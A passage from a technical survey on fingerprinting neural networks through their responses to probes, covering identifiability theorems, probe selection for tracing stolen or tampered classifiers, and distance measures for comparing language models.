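The first neuron starts the rise, the second turns it into a fall, and the third stops the fall at zero. Suppose a tester probes at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. One network has a hat at c = 0.55 with r = 0.02, and another has a hat at the same place with r = 0.04. Both return 0 on all eleven probes, but at x = 0.55 they return 0.02 and 0.04. Adding probes narrows the gaps, but a narrow enough hat still fits between them. Adaptive probing doesn't help, because every response is 0 until a probe lands under the hat.

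However, these two hats differ only between 0.51 and 0.59, which is 8% of the interval. If many random probes show no difference between two networks, any difference is probably confined to a small share of inputs. Sarangi and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for ReLU networks with bounded weights and inputs. Let the network have q parameters, H hidden neurons and L layers, counting the output layer. The tester draws at least

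N₁ = (6/ε) · [qL · ln(48eL(H + 1)/ε) + ln(2/δ)]

random probes, where e is Euler's number. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network of the same architecture that matches the suspect on all the probes differs from it on at most a share ε of inputs from the same distribution.

For the 13-parameter architecture with ReLU neurons and ε = δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 187,000 probes, which is enough but may be far more than necessary. The guarantee also depends on the tester's sampling distribution, so it provides little assurance about inputs that the distribution rarely produces.

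### Recording the inner layers

With hidden-layer probing, the tester sees each layer's inputs and outputs, so each layer becomes a separate, much smaller problem. The next table compares the guarantees for the 13-parameter network. In the formulas, q_max is the number of parameters in the largest layer and d_max is the width of the widest layer that feeds into another.

| Record and activation | What matching records guarantee | Formula | Probes |
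|---|---|---|---|
| Final output, analytic | Same function, for every network | 2q + 1 | 27 |
| All layers, analytic | Same function, for every network | q + q_max + 1 | 22 |
| All layers, tanh or sigmoid | Same weights, for almost every network | d_max + 1 | 5 |
| Final output, ReLU | Same output on 99% of inputs, with 99% probability | N₁ | 187,000 |
| All layers, ReLU | Same activations on 99% of inputs, with 99% probability | N₂ | 84,000 |

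N₂ is similar to N₁ but lacks the factor L in front of the logarithm, so the saving grows with depth.

The count is five because a neuron that receives four signals has five unknowns, four weights and a bias, and each probe gives one equation for them. The count depends on width but not on depth, so a tanh network with 100 layers of 1,000 neurons needs 1,001 probes. This tanh architecture needs all five probes. With only four, almost every such network has close neighbours that compute different functions but produce the same record.

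Much of the drop from 27 to 5 comes from allowing exceptions, since the guarantee for every network still requires 22. A network with two identical hidden neurons is an exception, because the activations can't show how the next layer divides its weight between them. The theorem with d_max + 1 probes also doesn't cover sine networks, because a sine neuron gives the same output for many different input sums.

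For attention, the tester can similarly reduce the number of probes by varying how many tokens each one contains. Take an attention layer with 512-dimensional tokens and eight heads of dimension 64. After removing the freedom to change basis inside the heads, it has 983,040 parameters, so the general theorem gives a count of nearly 2 million probes. Sarangi and colleagues prove that a suitable set of 4dh + 1 probes, where d is the token dimension and h the number of heads, determines the function of any single layer, which is 16,385 probes in this example. For a stack of such layers with hidden-layer probing, d(2h + 1) + 1 = 8,705 probes are enough for almost every weight setting, whatever the number of layers.

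### Exact outputs and generic probes

The analytic theorems assume that the tester reads outputs as exact real numbers. On a real computer, which rounds outputs, probes can miss a difference between analytic networks just as they can between ReLU networks. Softplus, ln(1 + eᵗ), is a smooth, analytic version of ReLU. If the wider hat network uses softplus neurons, with their incoming weights and biases multiplied by 10,000 and their outgoing weights divided by the same number, it produces almost the same hat. Its responses to the eleven probes are no longer exactly zero, so in principle they carry information about the hat. But they are all below 10⁻⁴⁷, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero because the smallest positive number it can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The identification theorem gives no bound on how far apart two functions can be when their responses differ by, say, one part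 in a million.

A label reveals less about a network than a score does. Suppose a classifier has a single parameter t between 0 and 1 and labels an input x "cat" if x > t. If the interface returns the score x − t, one probe reveals t. If it returns only the label, no finite number of probes reveals t exactly. Ten adaptive probes that each halve the remaining interval locate t to within 1/1,024, while ten evenly spaced fixed probes locate it to within 1/11. If a network returns sampled text, the tester can only estimate the response, which the theorems assume is known.

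The probes must also be generic. The functions sin(x) and sin((1 + 2π)x) agree at every integer, so even infinitely many integer probes can't distinguish them, although at x = 0.5 they return 0.48 and −0.48. Random real numbers avoid such coincidences with probability 1, but digital inputs always come from a grid. Text prompts for language models form a countable set, which has zero volume among all possible sequences of token vectors, so a theorem that holds for almost any choice of probes may not hold for them. The figure of 14 billion probes therefore doesn't mean that a tester could identify a commercial model by sending it that many prompts. The tester would have to feed the model arbitrary vectors in place of words, and would also need to know the architecture.

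### Why practice manages with far fewer

Most testers want to know which model on a list they are dealing with, and rarely try to determine its whole function. Identifying the model takes few random probes if the models differ often enough. Suppose every other model on a list of n disagrees with the suspect on at least a share p of inputs. The chance that a particular wrong model matches the suspect on all N random probes is at most (1 − p)^N, so the chance that any wrong model does is at most n(1 − p)^N. For 1.2 million models and p = 5%, 363 probes bring this below 1%.

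The length n of the list matters little because the bound depends on it only through ln n. The bound for ReLU networks has the same form but replaces ln n with the much larger term qL ln(48eL(H + 1)/ε), which reflects how many different patterns of agreement and disagreement the architecture can produce.

A few hundred probes are likely to miss small differences between models. If two models disagree on one input in 10,000, the same calculation gives about 186,000 probes instead of 363. A light fine-tune that changes a model's answers on only one narrow topic could easily be that close to its parent. The calculation also assumes that the suspect model is on the list.

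Predicting a property of a network also requires less than full identification. In one experiment, Sarangi and colleagues use 128 probes on small sine networks that each store an image. Each network takes two coordinates, returns three colour values and has two hidden layers of 32 neurons, for a total of 1,251 parameters. Under the general theorem, 2,503 probes would be needed. The final outputs on 128 probes give only 384 numbers, too few to fix 1,251 independent parameters. But the networks all come from similar training on similar images, so their weights are not arbitrary, and the task is only to name the kind of object in the picture. A predictor that works on such a collection may fail on a network from outside it, even though, by the universality theorem, a predictor with enough probes could handle both.

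### When outputs determine the weights

Outputs can reveal weights only up to parameter symmetries. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Stock and Gribonval found exactly when permutation and rescaling are the only ambiguity that remains. The responses over some bounded set of inputs determine the weights in this sense if and only if the network meets two conditions. No two hidden neurons may be "twins", which means that one neuron's incoming weights and bias are a multiple of the other's. And no group of hidden neurons may cancel out, in the sense that the products of their incoming and outgoing weights sum to zero. This pair of networks breaks the second condition:

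ρ(−x) + ρ(x − 1) = ρ(x) + ρ(1 − x) − 1

Both sides are zero between 0 and 1 and rise with slope 1 away from that interval in both directions. Their output biases are 0 and −1. Permutation and rescaling never change an output bias, so they cannot turn one network into the other.

A bounded set can still contain infinitely many inputs. Stock and Gribonval also prove a finite result for networks without twins in which every hidden neuron has some nonzero incoming and outgoing weights. For such a network with d inputs and n hidden neurons, some set of at most (d + 1)(n + 1) probes distinguishes it from all nearby weight settings, apart from rescalings. With one input and four hidden neurons, that is at most ten probes. The result is consistent with the hat argument because the choice of probes depends on the network and the result covers only nearby weight settings. They left open whether a finite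 set can also rule out distant alternatives.

Deep networks are harder to analyse, but Rolnick and Körding (2019) prove in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* that adaptive queries can recover the architecture and weights of many of them, up to permutation and rescaling. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. Neurons switch on or off at the borders between regions, and the arrangement of these borders is enough to determine the hidden layers.

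The proof requires neighbouring regions to have different linear functions. It also requires the borders of any two connected neurons to cross, since otherwise the weight between them may have no detectable effect on the output. Even then, the theorem excludes a zero-volume set of networks. Stock and Gribonval point out that Rolnick and Körding don't describe this set explicitly. In experiments on small networks, Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers and most of the second layer of two-layer networks. They acknowledge that adding noise to the outputs makes the method fail.

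An attention layer's outputs can determine at most each head's products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O. If two heads have the same query–key product, only the sum of their value products is recoverable. Sarangi and colleagues cite 2026 results by Bhattamishra and colleagues, who recover a single head from queries that return one number, and by Kim and Kim, who extend this to several heads. Sarangi and colleagues also prove that if two attention layers agree on every three-token input, they agree on inputs of any length. With one token, the attention weight is always 1, so the response can't depend on the query–key product.

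Their attention theorems leave out feedforward blocks, normalization and causal masking (the rule that a token can't draw on later ones), and they assume that a query returns the exact output vector for every token. Commercial language models typically use all three and return text, so the theorems don't show that anyone could recover such a model's weights from its replies.

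## Choosing the probes

A tester needs fewer probes if they are chosen well. For the list of 1.2 million models, the bound falls from 363 probes to 37 if every wrong model disagrees with the suspect on 40% of inputs instead of 5%. The right probes also depend on the task. Tracing a stolen classifier requires probes whose responses survive changes to the model, while checking for tampering requires probes whose responses shift when the model is altered even slightly.

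Researchers have mostly worked on image classifiers, where small changes to pixels are easier to optimise than changes to the words of a prompt. They generate probes in five main ways.

| Probe | What the tester needs | How to make it | Why it should discriminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Only the input format | Draw pixel values at random | Training doesn't directly fix the response to noise |
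| Ordinary image | A dataset | Draw images at random | Different models disagree on some images |
| Misclassified image | A labelled dataset and the reference model's labels | Keep the images that the reference model gets wrong | Accurate models share right answers more often than errors |
| Near-boundary input | Usually the reference model's weights, to compute gradients | Change an image until the label is about to switch or has just switched | The boundary's exact position depends on random details of training |
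| Jointly optimised input | Collections of derived and unrelated models | Train the probes together with a classifier of the responses | The training objective is separation itself |

Noise takes the least work to produce. *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware* (2020) used it to find backdoors, which are hidden triggers that redirect a classifier's predictions to a chosen class. In one test, a score computed from the responses to noise detected a backdoored network in 0.4 seconds, even though the network's accuracy on ordinary inputs was 99.42%. The test detects an abnormality but doesn't identify the model. Noise can also be the starting point for optimised probes. According to Maho and colleagues, *Intrinsic Examples*, by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, builds probes this way to check classifiers on phones and other edge devices.

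An ordinary image drawn at random separates two models with probability δ, the share of images on which they disagree. If the tester has few images, the ZestOfLIME method creates many variations of each one, but Godinot and colleagues say it takes 1,000 to 128,000 queries. They cite MetaV as an example of joint optimisation. Its trained detector takes two fingerprints and returns a probability of theft. MetaV needs class probabilities from the suspect model, and its detector may fail on kinds of modification missing from its training collection. Researchers who predict a network's properties from its outputs can learn their probes in a similar way.

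### Greedy selection from ordinary images

A tester with a large pool of ordinary images can choose probes from it deliberately instead of at random. Maho and colleagues tested this on 35 public ImageNet classifiers and 1,046 variants of them. They made the variants by methods such as pruning, quantization, JPEG compression of the inputs, and randomized smoothing, which adds noise to the input several times and combines the resulting labels. Every variant kept at least 85% of the original model's accuracy. A family can be an original model with all its variants, the variants made by one method, or a single model.

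To identify the suspect's family, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Run every known model on every image in advance and store the responses.
2. Treat all known models as candidates.
3. For each unused image, group the candidates by response and compute how many families would remain on average after sending it, if every candidate were equally likely to be the suspect.
4. Send the image with the lowest average, choosing at random among ties.
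5. Remove every candidate whose stored response differs from the suspect's.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until one family remains or no image can separate the rest.

If the tester already suspects a particular family, the algorithm instead tries to eliminate the models outside it. The score of an image x is then the expected number of outsiders left:

s(x) = Σ_y (outsiders that answer y) × (share of family members that answer y)

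For example, in a test with four family members and six outsiders, all four members and three outsiders label image A "cat", so A scores 3. On image B, two members answer "cat" and two "fox", while one outsider answers "cat", one "fox" and four "dog". B scores 1 × ½ + 1 × ½ = 1, so the algorithm sends B even though the family is split on it. An earlier version of the work, *FBI* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022), also offered a worst-case score that takes the largest term instead of the sum. The test is positive once no outsiders remain and negative once no family members remain.

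When detection succeeded, it took at most three queries and usually one. Identification took at most five. When the suspect returned its five most likely labels instead of only the top one, a single query identified 90% of the families. A single top label is rarely enough because all 35 originals are more than 70% accurate and so give most images the same label. The only failures were a few pairs of variants of the same original that gave identical responses on every image.

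The greedy algorithm optimizes one query at a time, so it may take three queries when two would be enough. If a single image would be enough, it finds that image at the first step. The number of queries grows slowly with the size of the list. For single models and top labels, each extra model added about 0.002 queries on average, whereas testing the hypotheses one by one would add at least 0.5.

If the suspect may not be on the list, Maho and colleagues instead send a random selection of images and measure the statistical dependence between the two sets of responses. Images that every model gets right don't help tell models apart, and on very hard images even a variant's label is close to random, so it no longer resembles the original's. For detection, they used a mix of 30% images that the original model classifies correctly and 70% that it gets wrong. At a false-positive rate of 5%, this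 detected 95% of the variants with about 150 queries when the suspect returned only its top label, or 110 when it returned three labels.

Choosing the images on which the known models' labels vary most worked even better, but it requires the tester to run many models in advance.

### How many models a few probes can separate

That last rule scores each image separately, which can waste queries. *Boosting the Uniqueness of Neural Networks Fingerprints with Informative Triggers* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses the problem with information theory. A trigger is their word for a probe. Identifying one of n equally likely models without error takes log₂ n bits. Zhang and colleagues point out that responses are neither uniformly distributed nor independent of one another, so counting possible labels greatly overstates how much information a probe supplies.

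For example, if 90% of the models give the correct label for a probe and the rest split evenly among four wrong ones, the response carries only 0.67 bits. Ten such probes supply at most 6.7 bits, enough to separate about 100 models, even though ten probes with 1,000 possible labels each allow 10³⁰ combinations of responses.

Overlap between probes lowers this further. For example, probe A might split eight candidate models into two groups of four, probe B might repeat that split, and probe C might single out one model in each group. Individually, A and B each provide 1 bit of information and C provides 0.81, so choosing the two probes with the most individual information gives A and B, which together leave four candidates. A and C together leave either three candidates or one. Zhang and colleagues build the probe set greedily, each time adding the probe with the largest conditional mutual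 information, which measures how much its response adds to what the earlier probes reveal about the model's identity. This measure also gives less weight to probes whose responses vary randomly among copies of one model, because that variation contains no information about the copy's origin. Their selection step works with any method of generating probes, and they also derive the first necessary condition on the number of probes needed for tracing.

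### Inputs the reference model gets wrong

The simplest targeted probe is an image that the reference model misclassifies. Choosing one requires no candidate list or gradients. The owner sends the image to the suspect model, and the test flags the suspect as stolen if it makes the same mistake. Godinot and colleagues call this the Anna Karenina heuristic, after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way.

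An exact copy always fails this test, so the only possible error is to flag a different model. Let α and α′ be the accuracies of the reference and the suspect, and δ the share of images on which they disagree. The chance that a misclassified image separates them is

δ_C ≥ (δ − (1 − α′)) / (1 − α)

Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, the reference model classifies 750 correctly (α = 0.75), the suspect classifies 800 correctly (α′ = 0.80), and the two disagree on 300 (δ = 0.30). If they disagree on an image the reference gets right, the suspect must be wrong, and the suspect is wrong on only 200 images. At least 100 of the disagreements therefore fall among the 250 images the reference gets wrong, so the disagreement rate on those images, δ_C, is at least 100/250 = 0.40, compared with 0.30 for images chosen at random.

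The bound favours mistakes as probes only when it exceeds δ, which requires δ > (1 − α′)/α, or about 0.27 here. At δ = 0.25 it guarantees only 0.20, though the true value may be higher.

Repeating the test helps, but the result depends on the decision rule. Godinot and colleagues suggest a majority vote. If each probe separates two unrelated models with probability 0.40, most probes will usually match, and the vote will flag an unrelated model. Flagging only suspects that match on all ten probes reduces the chance of this error to 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, compared with 2.8% for random images. But that rule would miss a copy if fine-tuning had changed its response to one probe, so a practical test needs a threshold on the share of matches.

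Godinot and colleagues compared the heuristic with published methods on two benchmarks. ModelReuse contains classifiers for dog breeds and for flowers, and SACBench uses CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The heuristic did better than the best existing method on the flower models and about as well on the dog-breed models and SACBench. The next table gives the share of stolen models that each method detected with 100 queries at a false-positive rate of 5%. IPGuard, the method of Cao and colleagues, and ModelDiff use near-boundary inputs. Like the heuristic, SAC uses misclassified images, but it compares the pattern of similarities among the responses. In model extraction, the thief trains a new model on the original's outputs.

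| Method | Exact copy | Fine-tuned | Pruned | Extracted from probabilities | Extracted from labels | Adversarial label extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | 100% | 100% | 71% | 46% | 7% | 6% |
| IPGuard | 100% | 100% | 94% | 64% | 12% | 2% |
| ModelDiff | 100% | 100% | 94% | 59% | 14% | 16% |
| ZestOfLIME | 100% | 100% | 86% | 74% | 38% | 29% |
| SAC | 100% | 100% | 92% | 81% | 59% | 100% |
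| Anna Karenina | 100% | 100% | 91% | 78% | 46% | 92% |

Random images detected every exact and fine-tuned copy, so those tasks can't show that a more complex method is better. The methods do differ in detecting extracted models, where SAC beat the heuristic. Godinot and colleagues also found that SACBench's models lack variety, and that its stolen and unrelated pairs are unusually easy to separate by their responses to misclassified images. A high average on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a method is good.

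In experiments that combined methods, starting IPGuard's search from misclassified images raised its detection rate on ModelReuse by ten percentage points. Most methods stopped improving after 50 to 100 queries. SAC and ModelDiff got worse between 100 and 400 queries, perhaps because similarities among responses grow with the number of probes even for unrelated models.

On harder tests, the heuristic has fallen behind. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, tested 120 modified copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier against 120 independently trained models. They measured the AUC, which is the probability that a random copy matches the fingerprint better than a random independent model does, so 0.5 is chance. The heuristic scored 0.723 and their boundary method, AnaFP, scored 0.957. *IrisFP* (2026), which introduces another boundary method,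 reports more mixed results. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, IrisFP scored 0.978 against adversarial training and the heuristic scored 0.727, but against distillation IrisFP scored 0.712 and the heuristic 0.885. For a larger classifier, the heuristic produced 200 probes in 11 seconds, while IrisFP took about an hour. In both papers, the developers of the new method ran the comparison.

### How far a probe should be from the boundary

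Boundary methods start from an image and use the reference model's gradients to find a small change to the image that changes the model's label for it. A probe right on the decision boundary may get a different label after a harmless switch to half-precision arithmetic, while one too far past it gets the same label from independent models.

Yang and colleagues calculate how far to go. They begin with an image that the reference classifies confidently and find the smallest change that flips its label. If that change has length d, they multiply it by a stretch factor τ that has to satisfy

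1 + 2s/(g·d) < τ < m/(2L·d)

The lower limit ensures robustness. The reference's margin, the gap between its top two logits, grows at a rate of about g past the boundary. A modification that moves each logit by at most s can reduce this margin by at most 2s, so the probe has to be far enough past the boundary for its margin to exceed 2s. The upper limit ensures uniqueness. In independent models, the original label's logit leads every other by at least m at the starting image, and each logit changes at a rate of at most L on the way to the probe. These models therefore keep the original label as long as 2L·τ·d is less than m.

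With the invented values d = 0.5, g = 4, s = 0.3, m = 6 and L = 3, τ must be between 1.3 and 2. If a heavier modification raises s to 1.2, the lower limit rises to 2.2, so no probe from this image meets both conditions.

That often happens in practice. Yang and colleagues estimate s from six derived models, and m and L from six independent ones. When they chose values of m and L that held for 80% or 90% of the estimates, no probes qualified. Using medians instead gave 56 probes and the AUC of 0.957. Loosening the limits much further produced 1,158 probes but lowered the AUC to 0.896. The formula therefore helps in choosing the distance but doesn't guarantee that a given probe is robust or unique, so the test has to rely on many probes together.

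The AUC also depended on how the network was modified. It was 1.000 for pruning and 0.979 for fine-tuning, but 0.756 for distillation, which trains a new network with its own decision boundary.

Other methods search for sets of related probes. *United We Stand, Divided We Fall* argues that single boundary points are too sensitive to small shifts and can cause unrelated models to be identified as copies, so it replaces them with sequences of increasingly adversarial inputs. *IrisFP* places groups of probes near the point where all the class regions meet, with a small margin in favour of one class. Setting that margin too low or too high reduced its AUC, in line with the trade-off in Yang and colleagues' formula.

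Ordinary images can avoid part of the problem. In Maho and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet, every way of selecting ordinary images beat their implementation of IPGuard at both 100 and 200 queries. The gap was widest for randomized smoothing, which distorts the boundary that IPGuard's probes depend on. With ordinary images, the detection rate stayed above 85% for every type of modification.

### Checking that a deployed classifier is unaltered

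To detect changes that a cloud provider makes to a classifier, Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, place probes where K classes are tied. They choose the K most likely classes for an image and adjust its pixels to maximise

−Σ yᵢ log yᵢ

where the sum runs over those classes and yᵢ is the probability of class i. The maximum occurs when the classes are equally likely. Making the probes requires the weights, but the check needs only top labels, and a single mismatch counts as tampering.

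Bai and colleagues define sensitivity as the cross-entropy between the outputs before and after tampering. Assuming that tampering changes each probability by zero on average, they find that an input on which K classes tie has sensitivity log K. However, their formula gives the same value if nobody tampers with the model, so it doesn't explain why ties among more classes make tampering easier to detect. A simpler explanation is that if a random shift is equally likely to put any of the K classes on top, the label changes with probability 1 − 1/K, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten.

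In experiments on attacks that change a CIFAR-10 classifier's answer on particular inputs, one probe detected 35.7% of cases with K = 2 and 65.2% with K = 10. Five probes with a large enough K detected every case of every type of tampering tested. The experiments also simulated an attacker who had 1,000 other probes of the same kind and trained the altered model to keep the original labels on them. Detection with fresh probes fell by only about 10%.

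The sensitive samples of He and colleagues are meant to detect tampering, including model compression, which an owner might have permitted. If so, a test that treats any mismatch as tampering will wrongly implicate an honest provider. Sensitive probes can also miss changes. When Maho and colleagues tried these samples on ImageNet classifiers, 20 probes could not distinguish the originals from half-precision or JPEG variants. Greedy selection from ordinary images needed at most two queries and failed only for five of the 35 models after their last layer was pruned, but it had the advantage of access to every possible variant in advance.

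### When the provider recognises the probes

A dishonest provider can answer the probes with the original model and serve the altered one to everyone else, if it can recognise them. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) shows that sensitivity to tampering makes probes easier to recognise, because a provider with both models can see which inputs they label differently. Let Δ be the average probability that tampering changes a probe's label, minus the same probability for an ordinary input. The paper proves that some rule can tell probes from ordinary inputs with a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on the two groups) of at least (1 + |Δ|)/2.

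Hoque and colleagues tested five methods of choosing probes on three architectures and three datasets. For each of the nine combinations they made 30 altered models, 270 in all, using six kinds of change such as backdoors, pruning and fine-tuning of the last layer. They measured how often the labels changed on 500 probes from each method and on 500 ordinary images. Bai and colleagues' probes changed labels 45.8% of the time and ordinary images 7.1%, so the difference, Δ, was 0.387 and the guaranteed balanced accuracy was 69.3%.

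Actual detectors did much better. Hoque and colleagues trained classifiers on information a provider has when it runs the model. When the provider knew which method the owner used, these classifiers recognised 96.1% to 100% of the probes.

SDBF and PublicCheck look for probes near decision boundaries, while MiSentry optimises probes against a collection of altered models and keeps the entropy of their outputs in the normal range. The next table shows how many queries the owner needs on average to observe ten changed labels. The figures without filtering are calculated from the measured rates of label change.

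| Probes | Labels changed by tampering | Queries without filtering | Queries with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 45.8% | 22 | 61,400 |
| SDBF | 49.4% | 20 | At least 450,000 |
| He and colleagues | 13.0% | 77 | 96,400 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% | 34 | 2,602 |
| MiSentry | 20.8% | 48 | 1,651 |
| Ordinary images | 7.1% | 141 | 143 |

Filtering by the provider can make the most efficient probes the least efficient, depending on what the provider knows about them, but it barely affects ordinary images. A detector trained only on MiSentry's probes caught about a quarter of PublicCheck's. The owner then needed 66 queries with PublicCheck's probes for a 95% chance of seeing ten changes, compared with 221 with ordinary images.

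Sensitivity explains only part of the detectors' success. The probes from He and colleagues had the smallest Δ, 0.059, which guarantees a balanced accuracy of only 52.9%, yet the detectors recognised 99.8% of them. Hoque and colleagues attribute much of the difference to traces that the optimisation leaves in the probes.

Hoque and colleagues also tried to make probes harder to recognise by keeping both the outputs and the inner activations close to those of ordinary images. Detection fell to 60.5% on average, partly because the method failed to modify 26.2% of its starting images. The images it did modify changed labels 7.19% of the time, hardly more often than ordinary images. Natural images that the reference model gets wrong would contain no traces of optimisation, and the theorem still applies to them if tampering changes their labels more often than usual. Hoque and colleagues did not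 test how easily a provider could pick out such images.

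## Comparing responses and indexing collections of models

After collecting the responses, the tester must decide what to compare and how to measure the difference. Repeating the measurement for every pair of models in a collection produces an index, a map or tree that puts similar models close together.

### Three ways to represent responses

Godinot and colleagues found three representations in the published methods for classifiers. In the table, h(x) is a model's response to probe x, d is any measure of difference, and s is the number of probes.

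| Representation | What the fingerprint contains | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Raw outputs | h(x₁), …, h(xₛ) | s responses |
| Paired differences | d(h(x), h(u)) for each pair of probes, where u may be an altered copy of x | s/2 numbers |
| Similarity matrix | d(h(xᵢ), h(xⱼ)) for every i and j | s² numbers |

A tester can compare raw outputs only if both models use the same labels. Suppose one classifier labels three photographs cat, cat, dog, and another labels them P7, P7, P2. None of the labels match, but both models put the first two photographs in one class and the third in another, so their similarity matrices are identical. Paired differences and similarity matrices work when the labels differ because each number comes from comparing two outputs of the same model.

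Comparing a model's responses with each other could help to catch a thief who retrains a stolen classifier for a new task. In Godinot and colleagues' tests, ModelDiff, which uses paired differences, and SAC, which uses a matrix, detected every copy transferred to another dataset. IPGuard and the Anna Karenina heuristic also detected all of them from raw labels, so these tests don't show that the extra complexity helps. If the suspect model returns only ranked labels, Maho and colleagues know of no way to fingerprint it across different tasks. A similarity matrix loses information, since a classifier that always swaps "cat" and "dog" has the same matrix as one that doesn't.

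The matrix idea extends to text. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, gave 10,000 prompts to 32 language models from six families. They turned each reply into a vector with a sentence-embedding model, which gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. One of their three measures, the Gromov–Wasserstein discrepancy, uses only the distances among each model's own replies. It is based on the matching between two models' replies that best preserves those distances, regardless of which prompt produced each reply. Models clustered by family under all three measures.

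### Four distances

The simplest distance between two models f and g is the share of disagreements, where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise:

D = (1/s) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ g(xᵢ)]

Maho and colleagues use mutual information instead, which measures how much one model's response reveals about the other's. If Y and Z are the two models' responses and P is their frequency over the probes, the distance is

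D = 1 − I(Y; Z) / H(Y, Z)

I(Y; Z) = Σ P(y, z) log [P(y, z) / (P(y) P(z))], H(Y, Z) = −Σ P(y, z) log P(y, z)

The mutual-information distance is 0 if each response determines the other and 1 if the responses are independent. Because a thousand classes give a million possible pairs of responses, Maho and colleagues first reduce each response to the rank of the correct class in the returned list, or 0 if that class is missing. If a model returns only its top label, the reduced response records only whether the model was right. Suppose two models are each right on 50 of 100 images, both right on 45 and both wrong on 45. Their reduced responses differ on only 10% of the images, yet the mutual-information distance is 0.64, so a threshold chosen for one distance can't be used for the other. The mutual-information distance is also undefined if both models are always right, so Maho and colleagues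 make sure the probe set includes images that are misclassified.

For sampled replies, the Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two models' answer distributions P and Q with their average M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σₐ P(a) log₂ [P(a)/M(a)] + ½ Σₐ Q(a) log₂ [Q(a)/M(a)]

The tester has to estimate these probabilities by counting answers, which works for one-word replies but not for paragraphs, because the same paragraph hardly ever occurs twice. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) replaces counting with a kernel k, a function that scores the similarity of two texts:

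MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent replies from one model, and y and y′ are independent replies from the other. The result is large if each model's replies resemble one another more than they resemble the other model's. The kernel determines which differences the comparison can detect. For example, a kernel that compares only the opening words will miss a difference in how replies end.

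### A worked example

Suppose two models, A and B, answer the request "Name a colour" with these invented probabilities:

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Green | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| Red | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 |

For model A, the sum in the Jensen–Shannon formula is 0.7 log₂(0.7/0.55) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.15) = 0.068. For model B it is 0.065, so the divergence is 0.067.

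For MMD, let the kernel be 1 if two replies are the same and 0 otherwise. Two replies from A match with probability 0.54, two from B with probability 0.36, and one from each with probability 0.38, so MMD² is 0.54 + 0.36 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.14. The share of disagreements is a bad measure for sampled text. In this example, a reply from A and a reply from B differ 62% of the time, but two replies from B differ 64% of the time, so by that measure B seems closer to A than to itself.

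A real tester has only samples, and two samples from the same model rarely have exactly the same counts. If a probe has K possible answers and each sample contains n replies, the expected Jensen–Shannon divergence between two samples of one model is roughly

(K − 1) / (4n ln 2)

With three answers and 30 replies per sample, this is 0.024. Sampling noise also raises the expected measured divergence between A and B from 0.067 to about 0.09. With 10 replies per sample, two samples of A differ by 0.09 on average, more than the true divergence between A and B. MMD doesn't have this upward bias if the tester leaves out each reply's comparison with itself. The estimate for two samples of one model then averages zero, though individual estimates can be negative.

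Using more probes reduces the measurement's variance but not its bias. With 30 replies, the same-model divergence on one probe has a mean and a standard deviation of about 0.024 each. Averaging over 40 similar probes lowers the standard deviation to 0.004 but leaves the mean at 0.024.

### Calibrating the threshold on unrelated models

The threshold must be above the same-model distance, or the test will reject exact copies. To find out how high it can be, the tester measures the distance from the reference model to models known to be unrelated. Suppose that, out of 100 unrelated models, the closest six are at distances 0.05, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.13. A threshold of 0.12 wrongly matches five of the 100, a false-positive rate of 5%. The test would match an exact copy at about 0.024 but miss a heavily fine-tuned copy at 0.15.

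If 5 of 100 unrelated models are falsely matched, the true false-match rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Showing a rate of 0.1% takes thousands of unrelated models. Maho and colleagues calibrated their threshold on 36,754 combinations of a classifier and a family it didn't belong to, setting it so that 5% of those combinations fell below it. They couldn't have derived the threshold by assuming that unrelated models respond independently, because the distance between unrelated classifiers on randomly chosen images rarely reached 1, the value for independent responses.

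The choice of unrelated models also affects the threshold. If they are all old or specialised, they may be unusually far from the reference, and the tester will set the threshold too high to judge a recent, independent suspect correctly.

### A map from log-likelihoods

A tester who can get a model's probability for a given text doesn't need to sample replies. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (Oyama and colleagues, 2025) uses such probabilities to place 1,018 language models on one map. The probes are 10,000 passages, averaging 972 bytes, from the Pile, a large text collection. Model i's fingerprint is the list of log-probabilities ℓᵢ(x₁), …, ℓᵢ(x_N) that it assigns to the passages.

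The method subtracts each model's average log-probability, then each passage's average across models, which leaves a vector qᵢ for model i. The squared distance between two vectors approximates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ℓᵢ(x) − ℓⱼ(x) over texts x drawn from model i:

2 KL(pᵢ, pⱼ) ≈ Var[ℓᵢ(x) − ℓⱼ(x)] ≈ ‖qᵢ − qⱼ‖² / N

When δ = ℓᵢ(x) − ℓⱼ(x) is small, the KL divergence is about half the variance of δ over texts from model i. Model j's probabilities add up to 1, so the average of e^(−δ) over these texts is exactly 1. For small δ, e^(−δ) is close to 1 − δ + δ²/2, so the average of δ must be about half the average of δ². The average of δ is the KL divergence, and the average of δ² is nearly the variance.

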